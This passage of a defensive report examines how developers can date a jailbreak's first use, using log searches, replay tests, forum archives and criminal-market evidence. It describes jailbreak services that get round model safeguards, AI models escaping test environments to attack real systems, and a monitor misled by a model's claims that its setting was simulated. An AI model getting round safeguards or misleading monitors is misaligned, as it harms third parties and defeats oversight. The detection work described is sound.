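Developers can also fail to record things by accident. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed such a case on its human feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

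The cause was a flag intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. According to the risk report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic must still have had the raw transcripts, because it later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the affected period. But the safety system had kept no record of its own and no alert had reached a reviewer, so the only way to find a suspicious exchange was to go back to the transcripts.

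The rescan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but it is weaker evidence about the transcripts the rescan didn't mark, because it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The scan looked at what people typed, and a jailbreak may disguise the request there.

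Because the text survived, Anthropic could still search for misuse after eleven months without any alerts. If the same fault had affected API traffic kept for only 30 days, about ten of the eleven months would have been unrecoverable by the time anyone noticed. However, successful misuse in the surviving traffic would not show when a jailbreak was first used against the biological classifiers, because there were no classifiers to bypass.

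How long the fault lasted is more worrying. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and the company now thinks other, similar problems are more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern. A developer that finds no early uses should therefore check that its logging was working on every route to the model before concluding there were none.

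The Next Web describes a second incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks before an outsider's tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained the incident within 90 minutes. This was not a jailbreak, but it followed the same pattern, in that the problem took much longer to discover than to fix.

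### The case for keeping less, and for keeping more

Offering zero retention to every customer would "greatly hamper" the detection of misuse, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. This argument is strongest for attacks spread over many sessions and accounts, which a classifier can't detect by checking one request at a time. It supports keeping logs for some period, but doesn't by itself support 30 days. Anthropic expects a biological weapons attempt to last weeks or months, so a 30-day log could miss the start of one still under way. A jailbreak may have been in use for much longer, so the need to date it is an even stronger reason to keep logs for more than 30 days.

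The main objection to keeping logs longer is that almost all the text in them belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. Businesses told Anthropic that they handle privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. They also said that if another company holds such data, they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Longer retention also increases the amount of data a thief could steal. For Fable 5, Anthropic responded by restricting access to a small group of reviewers and recording every access. Reviewers can open a conversation only if it is flagged for serious harm or the customer asks. These controls reduce the risk of snooping, but they don't satisfy a bank whose regulator objects to the data being stored at all.

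The law can also require developers to delete logs or to keep them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping identifiable personal data longer than their purposes require. Preventing serious misuse could justify keeping logs for a fixed period, but it would be hard to justify keeping everything indefinitely in case a jailbreak is discovered one day. In May 2025, however, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty to keep new ones lasted until that September. OpenAI stored this data separately and restricted its use to meeting legal obligations, so its safety staff could not simply search those months of old conversations for jailbreaks.

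A developer could get much of the benefit without keeping everyone's text for longer. It could suspend deletion for suspect accounts when a report arrives, and keep hashes of prompt fragments from customers who agree to it. It could also keep a small random sample of conversations for a year or two. If a jailbreak were used once a day, a 1% sample would first include it an average of 99 days after its first use, the same delay as with a detector that flags 1% of uses. But the sample would include uses that no detector had flagged.

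## Searching old logs for earlier uses

A search of old logs can get the date of first use wrong in either direction. If it misses the true first use, the discovery lag comes out too short. If it mistakes an innocent conversation for an early use, the lag comes out too long. Suppose the developer in the invented case kept all its logs since the model's release on 1 March and chose the same-exploit rule. It could then work through seven steps:

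1. Describe the known jailbreak. Staff remove the payload from the reported prompt, note the wording and structure of what remains, and collect any variants they already have. They also list every model version and every route to the model, since each may have separate logs.
2. Run a broad first filter over every stored conversation. It has to be cheap, so it might look for shared fragments of text. It should let through plenty of innocent conversations, because later steps can remove a false match but can't bring back a use that the filter dropped.
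3. Score the candidates with a slower and more careful classifier, and set aside the low scores.
4. Check whether the model's response was harmful. A refusal means the attempt failed.
5. Replay the exploit on the model version of that day, with other harmful requests as payloads.
6. Review the remaining candidates by hand, oldest first. Only the earliest date matters, so reviewers can stop soon after they confirm one.
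7. Record the earliest confirmed use, the logs that the search covered, and any older candidate that reviewers could not settle.

No developer appears to have published the results of searching its old logs for earlier uses of a jailbreak. Evidence about how well the steps work comes from research datasets, a search for a different kind of AI incident, and software security.

### The replay test

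The Active Monitoring method of Piet and colleagues is an example of steps 4 and 5. It first drops any conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool rates the response as harmless. A language model then isolates the suspected exploit, correctly 95% of the time. The method inserts ten known harmful requests into the exploit, one at a time, each for a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. It sends the resulting prompts to Mistral 7B, a small open model. If the answers contain at least five of these types of harm, the method classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

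Piet and colleagues count types of harm because a model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the prompt's original request again. Ten harmful answers of the same type suggest that the prompt works only for that original request. The researchers also chose requests that small models reliably refuse when asked plainly, so the exploit probably caused any harmful answer.

The method's 4.1% miss rate covers only jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. Many of these had failed, so they don't count as first use, but some were working jailbreaks with payloads too mild to set off the moderation tool. Piet and colleagues accept this loss because a jailbreak that becomes popular will soon turn up again with a worse payload. That is reasonable for monitoring live traffic, but in a search of old logs, the missed prompt may be the first use.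 In the invented lineage, prompt C of 20 March had a mild payload, so the moderation tool might well drop it. The search would then return prompt D of 2 April, which would shorten the estimated lag from 69 days to 56.

The developer should replay any prompt whose text matches the exploit, even if the logged answer looks mild. It can also send the underlying request without the exploit. If the model refuses that request but answered it inside the exploit, the exploit worked.

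Piet and colleagues replay everything on Mistral, which is enough to show that an exploit can work on some model. To date first use on a particular model, the developer needs the version it was running when the prompt was logged, with the same classifiers and settings. Most of the prompts that worked for Shen and colleagues on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed on the November version, so replaying them on the later version would have wrongly ruled most of them out. If the old version no longer exists, the developer has to rely on the logged answer alone.

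A failed replay doesn't prove much, because models answer the same prompt differently from one try to the next. An exploit that works one time in five will fail ten replays in a row about 11% of the time.

### Why a detector can miss a jailbreak's ancestors

In Piet and colleagues' test, a detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months of 2023 data as it faced jailbreaks newer than those it had learned from. A developer searching old logs does the reverse, training a detector on the reported version and using it to look for earlier, less polished ones. Piet and colleagues did not test this direction, so their 5.5% does not carry over, but the same problem should arise. If someone added a distinctive closing phrase in April and the detector has learned to rely on it, the detector will tend to miss the March versions. The misses would then be concentrated in the oldest logs, so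 the developer could find 95% of all uses, still miss nearly all of those from the first two weeks, and date the start of the exploitation too late.

The 2023 data may also understate the difficulty. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset come from a simulation of what users might have sent, based on votes at JailbreakChat, a website where people rated jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues treated the day on which a jailbreak's net votes peaked as the day it appeared, and discarded the earlier votes. This is reasonable for studying popular jailbreaks, but it removes the early period of scattered use that a search for first use is meant to find.

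One remedy is to work backwards in small steps. The developer trains its detector on matches from the latest week, searches the week before, adds what it finds and repeats. A similar method that moves forwards in time raised the share of jailbreaks that the detector caught from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But the method depends on having enough labelled data at the start. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector only a week of labelled data instead of a month, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining on its own labels and 98.0% with no retraining, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A developer with one reported prompt has much less than a week of data, so a person should check the new matches at each step, because the search may otherwise start matching a different jailbreak.

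Replay is less sensitive to wording, because it tests what a prompt does. Piet and colleagues tried replay and the regularly retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack missing from the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, replay caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. Replay mostly failed when part of the prompt was gibberish, because it could not separate the exploit from the payload.

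### How late the earliest find is likely to be

Suppose people use a jailbreak at random times, at a constant average rate of λ uses per day. The search finds each use with probability *r*, independently of the others. Here *r* is the search's recall, the share of past uses that it finds.

With probability *r*, the search finds the very first use and the date is exactly right. With probability 1 − *r*, it misses that use and the date is late. Since the search finds only a fraction *r* of the uses, the ones it finds arrive at an average rate of *r*λ per day, and the average wait for the next is 1/(*r*λ) days. The expected lateness is therefore

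$$E[\text{lateness}] = r \cdot 0 + (1-r)\cdot\frac{1}{r\lambda} = \frac{1-r}{r\lambda}$$

The earlier figure of 99 days for a detector that flags 1% of daily uses comes from the same formula. The table gives the average lateness for other values.

| Recall | One use every 2 days | One use every 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 days | 6 days |
| 0.6 | 1.3 days | 33 days |
| 0.3 | 4.7 days | 117 days |

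Even a poor search dates a frequently used jailbreak fairly well, but for a rarely used one, the error can be longer than the two months that Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer had for noticing a jailbreak. Individual errors also vary widely around the averages. With a recall of 0.6 and one use every 50 days, the date has a 60% chance of being exactly right and a 14% chance of being more than 90 days late.

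Recall must count unlogged uses as missed. If the developer logs 80% of traffic and its search finds 75% of the uses in those logs, recall is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Staff can estimate the 75% by adding known variants of the jailbreak to a copy of the logs and counting how many the search finds. Some variants should be crude or oddly worded, as early versions often are. Otherwise, the test will only measure how well the search finds easy cases.

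The formula can give too small a correction for two reasons. A jailbreak probably spreads slowly at first, so λ should be the rate in the early days, and dividing total uses by total days gives too high a rate. Misses also come in clusters. If the first user sends the same unusual version thirty times, the search will probably find all thirty or none, so they should count as closer to one use.

### How false hits make the date too early

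Suppose the developer searches 100 million old conversations with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It will get about 1,000 false hits, and any one of them could make the estimated date of first use too early. If they are spread evenly over a 30-day log, the earliest will fall, on average, about 43 minutes after the log begins. Without a review of the hits, the search would nearly always date first use to the first day of the log. A jailbreak older than the logs would produce the same result, so the developer could easily mistake false hits for evidence of one.

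A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is already demanding. The strictest rate at which Piet and colleagues report results is 1 in 1,000, which would produce 100,000 false hits in 100 million conversations. Their 19,650 harmless conversations are also too few to confirm a much lower rate. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 6,500, at 95% confidence, or about 15,000 false hits in the same 100 million conversations.

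Combining tests helps if they make different mistakes. If a filter wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, and a replay test wrongly flags 1 in 100 of those, the two together wrongly flag 1 in 100,000. But Piet and colleagues found a kind of prompt that both of their checks wrongly flag as a jailbreak. Mistral sometimes answers a harmful request that contains no jailbreak, and a prompt that has been answered once tends to be answered again with new payloads.

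That leaves human reviewers with a lot of work. If the true first use falls ten days into the 30-day log, about 333 false hits come before it. A reviewer who accepts one false hit in a hundred has a 96% chance of accepting at least one of them. Requiring two reviewers to agree cuts that chance to about 3%, provided their mistakes are unrelated.

Reviewers can also reject real hits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use for longer. In a search of old logs, dismissing the earliest real hit would make the estimated date of first use too late.

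### Anthropic's search for evaluation incidents

The best public test of a search on this scale came when Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems. It did so after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's testers had asked Claude to break into fictional targets and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The search did not involve jailbreaks by users, but as with a jailbreak, Anthropic was looking for a few events in a very large archive and did not know when they had started.

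Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest dating from April. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

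The earliest known date therefore moved back about three months. Anthropic had not scanned the January transcripts, so a better classifier would not have helped. It had used an AI agent to select the relevant transcripts, and the agent left some out, including these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the use of an agent to the number of transcripts and the wish to disclose quickly.

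Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic already knew about all four and ran the larger search to check for more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly presents that search as necessary to find them.

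The check is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of recall. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. These incidents were also conspicuous, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a successful jailbreak may take only a single exchange.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors would have flagged the incidents. In the case involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it was misled by Mythos 5's repeated written claims that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Jailbreaks are also text that misleads language models, so a model used to score old jailbreaks may be misled by some of them. Showing it only the response to each prompt, without the prompt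 itself, would reduce the risk.

Victims may not be able to supply information missing from the logs. By the time of its first report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations the report covered, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

### Early uses of software flaws

Software companies have searched old records in this way for years, usually just after someone discloses a serious flaw. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging library, became public in a tweet on 9 December 2021. *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure and evolution of evasion*, by Graham-Cumming and Martinho, reports that the internet company Cloudflare then found three attempts to exploit the flaw in its records from the early hours of 1 December, eight days before disclosure. The next attempt came nine minutes after the tweet.

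If Cloudflare had missed those three requests, the flaw would have looked unused before it became public. A search with a recall of 0.6 would miss all three about 6% of the time. According to The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021), Cloudflare's chief executive first gave 04:36 as the earliest time "so far", but the company kept searching and found an attempt at 03:58. Cisco, which sees different traffic, dated its first attack to 2 December. The first attempt may have come earlier than any of these dates. The dates are also for attempts or scanning, so they don't show that any attack succeeded.

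Attackers first used the Log4Shell exploit in its plain form, then disguised it once defenders began to block it. A simple text search would therefore have found the early attempts but missed many later ones. A developer investigating a jailbreak may see a disguised version first and need to find the plain one, so it should undo any encoding or odd spelling before comparing prompts.

The search for early uses of Heartbleed shows how a false hit can arise. Heartbleed, a flaw in the web encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read a server's memory. Days after its disclosure on 7 April 2014, the news site Ars Technica reported two possible attacks from months earlier. EFF, an American digital rights group, concluded that one might be a false positive, because the pattern matched an ordinary scanning tool, masscan. Errata Security's *no we werent scanning for hearbleed* (2014) explains that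 masscan and the Heartbleed scanners both broke off a connection halfway through its opening exchange, so both left the same message in a server's log.

The other report was harder to dismiss because a network operator had kept full copies of incoming traffic on magnetic tape, and traffic from November 2013 contained the same bytes as the published exploit. EFF found this troubling and asked other operators to look for similar traffic before anyone drew a firm conclusion. The copied traffic left fewer possible explanations than the error message in the first report. Similarly, a developer needs the full text of an old prompt, not just its classifier score, to test it.

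The longest gap comes from MOVEit, a file-transfer program used by companies. Its developer, Progress Software, warned customers of a flaw on 31 May 2023, after a criminal group called Clop had begun using it to steal data. According to SecurityWeek, the security company GreyNoise had seen possibly related scanning in early March. The consultancy Kroll then examined affected customers' server logs and found similar activity in April 2022 and July 2021. Kroll (2023) concluded that the attackers were likely experimenting with the flaw as far back as 2021.

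The earliest date moved from May 2023 to March 2023, and then to July 2021, about 22 months before the warning. Kroll found the oldest traces in customers' logs, which is encouraging for AI developers whose customers now hold some of the records. The attackers seem to have been testing the flaw in July 2021 and not yet stealing data, so whether that date counts as first use depends on the definition. Under the rule for jailbreaks, a test would count only if it succeeded.

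### What a search that finds nothing proves

A thorough search may find no early uses. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit the flaw before its disclosure. Their detector worked, because it picked up 5,948 attempts from 692 sources after disclosure, the first within 22 hours. They call the lack of earlier attempts strong evidence that nobody who knew of the flaw was scanning widely for vulnerable servers during the periods their data covered, but add that such scanning could have happened at other times.

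Those periods left large gaps. The flawed version of OpenSSL came out on 14 March 2012, almost 25 months before disclosure. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the network with the longest history, had full records for only about a fifth of that time. An attacker who targeted a few servers might never have touched any of the four networks. Their result is therefore compatible with the November 2013 tape, whether or not the tape shows a real attack.

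The same reasoning gives a limit for jailbreaks. With uses at rate λ and recall *r*, the chance of finding nothing in *T* days of logs is

$$P(\text{no finds}) = e^{-r\lambda T}$$

The probability that the search finds nothing falls below 5% once λ exceeds about 3/(*rT*). With a recall *r* of 0.6 and *T* = 30 days of logs, an empty result rules out, at 95% confidence, a jailbreak used more often than about once every six days. The search would have a 70% chance of missing a jailbreak used once every 50 days. So the developer can rule out regular use during those 30 days, but not occasional use.

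In August 2026, METR (2026) said that after an "initial scan" of its evaluations, it currently had no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. This wording is suitably careful, but a developer could also publish the numbers behind such a statement. For example, it might report that it found no uses between 28 April and 14 May, that its logs for those days covered 90% of traffic, and that the search found 30 of the 50 variants staff had hidden in the logs. Readers could then calculate that recall was about 0.54 and work out how much use the search could have missed.

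## Dating a jailbreak from public forums and archives

When the developer's own logs have expired, a public post may be the oldest surviving trace of a jailbreak. People share jailbreaks on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on prompt websites and in code repositories on GitHub, and archives keep copies of some of these pages for years. If a post shows that the jailbreak worked on a given model, first use on that model came no later than the day of the post. Writing *P* for that day, *F* for first use and *D* for the detection date,

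$$D - F \ge D - P$$

In the invented case, the lag was at least 13 days, based on the public posting, and at most 88 days, based on the model's release. The true figure was 69 days, but nothing in the post helps narrow the range.

Sometimes the earliest and latest possible dates of first use are very close together. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) records a success within two days of the model's launch, so the jailbreak must have first been used on Grok 4 in those two days.

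A post without evidence that the jailbreak worked shows only that the prompt existed by that date. The poster may never have got it to work, or may have used it on another model. Shen and colleagues found that 632 of the 803 accounts sharing jailbreaks did so only once, and they take this as a sign that most were amateurs with unreliable prompts. But on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 37 of 55 prompts from the largest families succeeded more than 80% of the time, as did 50 of 129 from smaller families. Most of the 55 had stopped working by November, so a copy reposted that December probably no longer worked.

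Replaying an old prompt can show that it could have worked, but not that anyone had used it. Replies to a forum post can help, because users often discuss whether the prompt works, and another user's report of success has its own date. A "jailbreak" tag is weaker evidence. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' dataset, and could confirm only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. More than a thousand of the rest were role-play stories written for a single purpose.

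### Where the records come from and how they go wrong

Shen and colleagues collected 168,687 Reddit posts from three subreddits, using the Pushshift archive and, after March 2023, the ArcticShift archive. On Discord, they checked the 20 largest servers that came up in a search for "ChatGPT" and found six with channels for sharing prompts. They added three websites and two existing datasets, neither of which had dates.

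On two of the subreddits, the researchers counted only posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks. They searched r/ChatGPT back to its creation and found no jailbreak from before February 2023, but they may have missed older posts without the tag. Their dates are therefore for first sightings, and a jailbreak's first post could be older.

Newer collectors can also miss the first post about a jailbreak. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 198 vulnerabilities from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Its Reddit collector favours threads with many comments relative to upvotes, because a lively discussion often means that someone has found something important. This is a sensible way to spot threats, but the first post may have had no replies.

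An edited post can contain text newer than its date. A Reddit post published in March and edited in May keeps its March date, so the jailbreak may have been added in May. An archive copy from March would show whether the post already contained the jailbreak.

Deletions and bans, by contrast, can make a jailbreak look newer than it is, since the oldest surviving post may be a copy of one that is gone. On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had grown from 13,500 users in Shen and colleagues' study to over 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). At the same time, X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking a punishable offence. Reddit also removed a request for a deepfake and the image someone had made in reply, probably from the same subreddit, according to a WIRED investigation relayed by the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025). These are good reasons to take content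 down, but anyone dating a jailbreak from those years now depends on copies made before the ban.

Discord is harder to archive because users need an invitation to join a server. A researcher who joins later can read old messages only if the server still exists and nobody has deleted them. Gasmi and colleagues' collector covers only public servers, so it misses private ones, where people have the most reason to keep a jailbreak secret.

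Dates on GitHub need the most care because authors can set them. Git, the software GitHub is built on, stores two dates with each change, or commit. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) explains that the author date is when someone originally made the change, and the commit date is when someone applied it to a repository. Rebasing, a common way of tidying a project's history, keeps the author date but resets the commit date to the time of the rebase. Each further rebase overwrites the previous commit date, according to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022). A jailbreak written in March can therefore have a commit date in June.

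A commit's author date can be far too early. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) notes that the history of the Go programming language appears to start in 1972, with a commit under the name of the computing pioneer Brian Kernighan, evidently as a tribute. A badly set clock can also date a commit to 1 January 1970. Both dates are obviously wrong, but someone who wants credit for inventing a jailbreak could backdate a commit by six weeks without raising suspicion.

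It is safer to rely on a date that someone other than the author recorded, such as the date of a reply or a web archive capture. A capture may come long after the page went up, but it shows that the page existed by then.

Public collections of real conversations are closer to direct evidence of use, but many don't help with dating. Creo and colleagues found that two of their sources had no dates and several others were concentrated in short periods. WildChat is more useful because its conversations have dates. Piet and colleagues wanted to use it as a source of harmless prompts and found 54 jailbreaks in it, though they tested these on Mistral and not on the model people were using.

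### How jailbreaks spread between platforms in 2023

Because Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts into families, they could follow a family from one platform to the next. The earliest family, which they call "Basic", contains the original "Do Anything Now" prompt. They first saw it on the subreddit r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other subreddits and Discord channels on 9 February, 32 days later. Families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

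The "Anarchy" family spread much more slowly. It started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was apparently deliberate, since users who wanted to avoid detection had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly. The earliest Anarchy prompt dates from 3 April 2023, so a developer that watched only Reddit would have first seen the family in late August.

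Subtracting the average delay of 23 days from a jailbreak's website date is an unreliable way to estimate when it first appeared elsewhere. Some delays were much longer, such as Anarchy's measured delay of 142 days, and the pattern of jailbreaks appearing elsewhere before reaching websites did not last. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the data. Two of the eleven largest families appeared only on a website called FlowGPT, so their website dates may well be the original ones. The measured delays also depend on which sources the researchers searched. If an older copy of Anarchy was in a Discord server they never joined, its real delay was longer than 142 days.

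Most jailbreak families leave much less evidence. On average, those with fewer than nine prompts appeared in two sources and were posted by two accounts over 42 days. If one of the two sources shuts down, half the record may be lost.

### Rebuilding a timeline from archived snapshots

Investigators can recover jailbreaks from a website that has closed, as they did with JailbreakChat. According to Fortune (2023), its founder collected jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums, added some of his own, and let visitors submit more and vote on which ones worked. Piet and colleagues retrieved 188 snapshots of the site from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, along with the votes for each jailbreak. The snapshots date from 26 February to 27 December 2023. After removing jailbreaks that needed several turns or had no place to insert a payload, they had 76 exploits.

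If an exploit is missing from one snapshot and present in the next, someone listed it between the two. There was one snapshot every 1.6 days on average, but some days had several and others had none.

Piet and colleagues needed a vote count for every day, so they filled the gaps between snapshots by linear interpolation. This works when votes arrive steadily, but it spreads a sudden surge across the whole gap. If an exploit gained 100 votes in one afternoon during a ten-day gap, the reconstruction would show ten votes a day for ten days.

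Half of the users in the simulation based on these votes were novices, who chose jailbreaks in proportion to each one's total votes. The other half were experienced users, who favoured whichever jailbreaks were gaining votes fastest. The simulation started each exploit's history on its peak voting day, which is too late because people have to find and try an exploit before they can vote for it. Suppose someone listed an exploit on 1 March, it gained two votes a day, and a popular post then brought it 60 votes on 20 April. The method would put its start at 20 April, 50 days after the listing.

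The listing may have come weeks after the original post, since the site copied many of its prompts from forums. The earliest snapshot that contains the exploit therefore gives only an upper bound on the date of first use, and searching Reddit and Discord for the same text may turn up an earlier date.

### Criminal sellers and leaked prompt logs

Criminals have to advertise the methods they sell, despite having reasons to hide them. The table compares the earliest dated trace of each of three criminal products with the date of a public report about it.

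| Product | Earliest dated trace | Public report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keanu's modified Grok | Forum post, February 2025 | June 2025 | About 4 months |
| Trim's methods for Claude Opus | Forum tutorial, 13 March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 130 days |
| Kriminal | Website certificate, 16 May 2026 | By 19 August 2026 | Up to 95 days |

None of these gaps is a discovery lag, because first use may have come before the earliest trace, and the developer may have known long before the public did. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out in September and covers operations the company had disrupted as far back as the previous December.

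The first case is a wrapper around xAI's Grok that a user called Keanu posted on the criminal forum BreachForums, according to Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025). The security company Cato Networks reported on it in June 2025. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes the link to Grok as likely, so the forum post alone would be weak evidence about any particular Grok model.

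*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a tutorial that Trim, a Russian-speaking seller, posted on a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026. It gave six named methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. Trim claimed to depend on them for income, and another user replied that they worked. If both were telling the truth, first use came before 13 March, perhaps well before. On 21 June, Trim returned with a finished hacking tool that uses Claude Opus 4.8. The March post does not show when the methods were first used on that version, because it refers only to Claude Opus.

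News coverage can misreport even a date this clear. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the same research but dates the tutorial to 31 March instead of 13 March, perhaps by swapping the digits. Anyone who relied on the news story would set the upper bound 18 days too late.

Kriminal is a subscription chatbot that its operators market to criminals as having no guardrails. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that it is a jailbreak prompt wrapped around rented models, mainly Grok. The site's security certificate was issued on 16 May 2026, which shows that someone controlled the web address by then, but not that the jailbreak worked. Sites renew certificates regularly, so there may have been an earlier one, which public certificate logs would show.

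It is also unclear which models Kriminal jailbroke. Its code lists versions of Grok 3, while the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* considers the link to Grok well supported because both the code and the chatbot's answers point to it, but only the code points to Anthropic's Claude. Kriminal also sends some work to Mistral and Llama models, and Trim recommended an open model with its safeguards removed when Claude refused. A screenshot of a harmful answer from either seller could therefore come from a model that nobody had to jailbreak.

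The detection date is not public either. According to SiliconANGLE, neither xAI nor Anthropic has said publicly whether it acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. Without a detection date, outsiders cannot calculate the lag, even if they know exactly when the exploitation began.

Prompt logs from attackers' own machines are better evidence of use than advertisements. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave these logs, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed a large collection of them in August 2026. Anthropic normally keeps API prompts for 30 days. Logs on an attacker's machine can last longer, so they could in principle date a jailbreak's use after the developer has deleted its own record.

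Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos got the logs because attackers had exposed them online by mistake. The sample therefore consists of careless attackers, and careful ones may behave differently. The jailbreak families in the logs are also hard to date. Talos found no sophisticated tricks, and attackers usually just claimed to have permission. Honest security testers often make similar claims, so an archive search would return many innocent matches and no obvious first use.

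### Are public jailbreaks found sooner?

Developers probably detect publicly shared jailbreaks sooner than private ones, though no study appears to have measured this. Developers can read public forums, and a jailbreak with thousands of users gives a monitoring system far more chances to catch it than one with a single user.

Shen and colleagues' tests weakly suggest that OpenAI had seen the popular jailbreak prompts and built its defences around them. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the most widely shared families of prompts fell by 85%. For the smaller families it fell by 75%, from 0.644 to 0.162, and three of their prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. But all of these prompts were public, so the comparison is little evidence about private ones, and we can't tell from a fix when OpenAI first noticed a prompt. One of the most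 effective prompts stayed online for over 240 days, which could reflect slow detection, slow fixing or both.

Gasmi and colleagues argue that communities often find jailbreaks weeks or months before formal security assessments do. They base this on earlier work, since their own analysis of 198 cases does not follow them over time. Even if they are right, a developer could be reading the forums long before anyone writes a formal assessment.

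Some attackers don't need a forum, and a jailbreak they use only in their own operations may never appear in an archive. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who turned to AI in September 2025 and used a jailbroken Gemini to help run the operation. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes criminals who relied on Claude Code in campaigns lasting several weeks.

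If developers detect public jailbreaks sooner than private ones, an estimate based on archives will understate the typical lag. Suppose 60 of 100 jailbreaks reach a forum and have an average lag of 20 days, while the other 40 stay private and average 120 days. The true average is 60 days, but the forum sample gives 20. Counting from the first post instead of first use shortens the estimate further, because it omits any private use before the post. For Anarchy, counting from its first appearance on Reddit would omit at least 142 days.

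Published criminal cases may be biased in the other direction. A jailbreak that stops working within a week is unlikely to end up in a commercial product or attract a security company's attention, so the jailbreaks in the table probably lasted longer than most. Averaging their gaps with those of ordinary forum jailbreaks can't be relied on to cancel the two biases, because nobody knows how large either is.

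## Bug bounty reports and disclosure records as dated evidence

People who find a jailbreak sometimes report it to the developer instead of posting it on a forum. The report leaves a record with several dates, some of which limit when the jailbreak could have been first used or detected. In the invented case, suppose the researcher who sent the report on 20 May first got the jailbreak to work on the deployed model on 6 May and published an account of it on 1 September.

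| Event in the record | Invented date | Limit on first use | Limit on the detection date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 6 May | No later than this | None |
| Submission | 20 May | No later than this | No earlier than this, if the developer learned of the jailbreak from the report |
| Acknowledgement | 21 May | Nothing new | No later than this, if a person understood the report before replying |
| Reproduction | 28 May | Nothing new | No later than this |
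| Fix | 4 June | Nothing new | No later than this, if the developer aimed the fix at this jailbreak |
| Publication | 1 September | No later than this | None |

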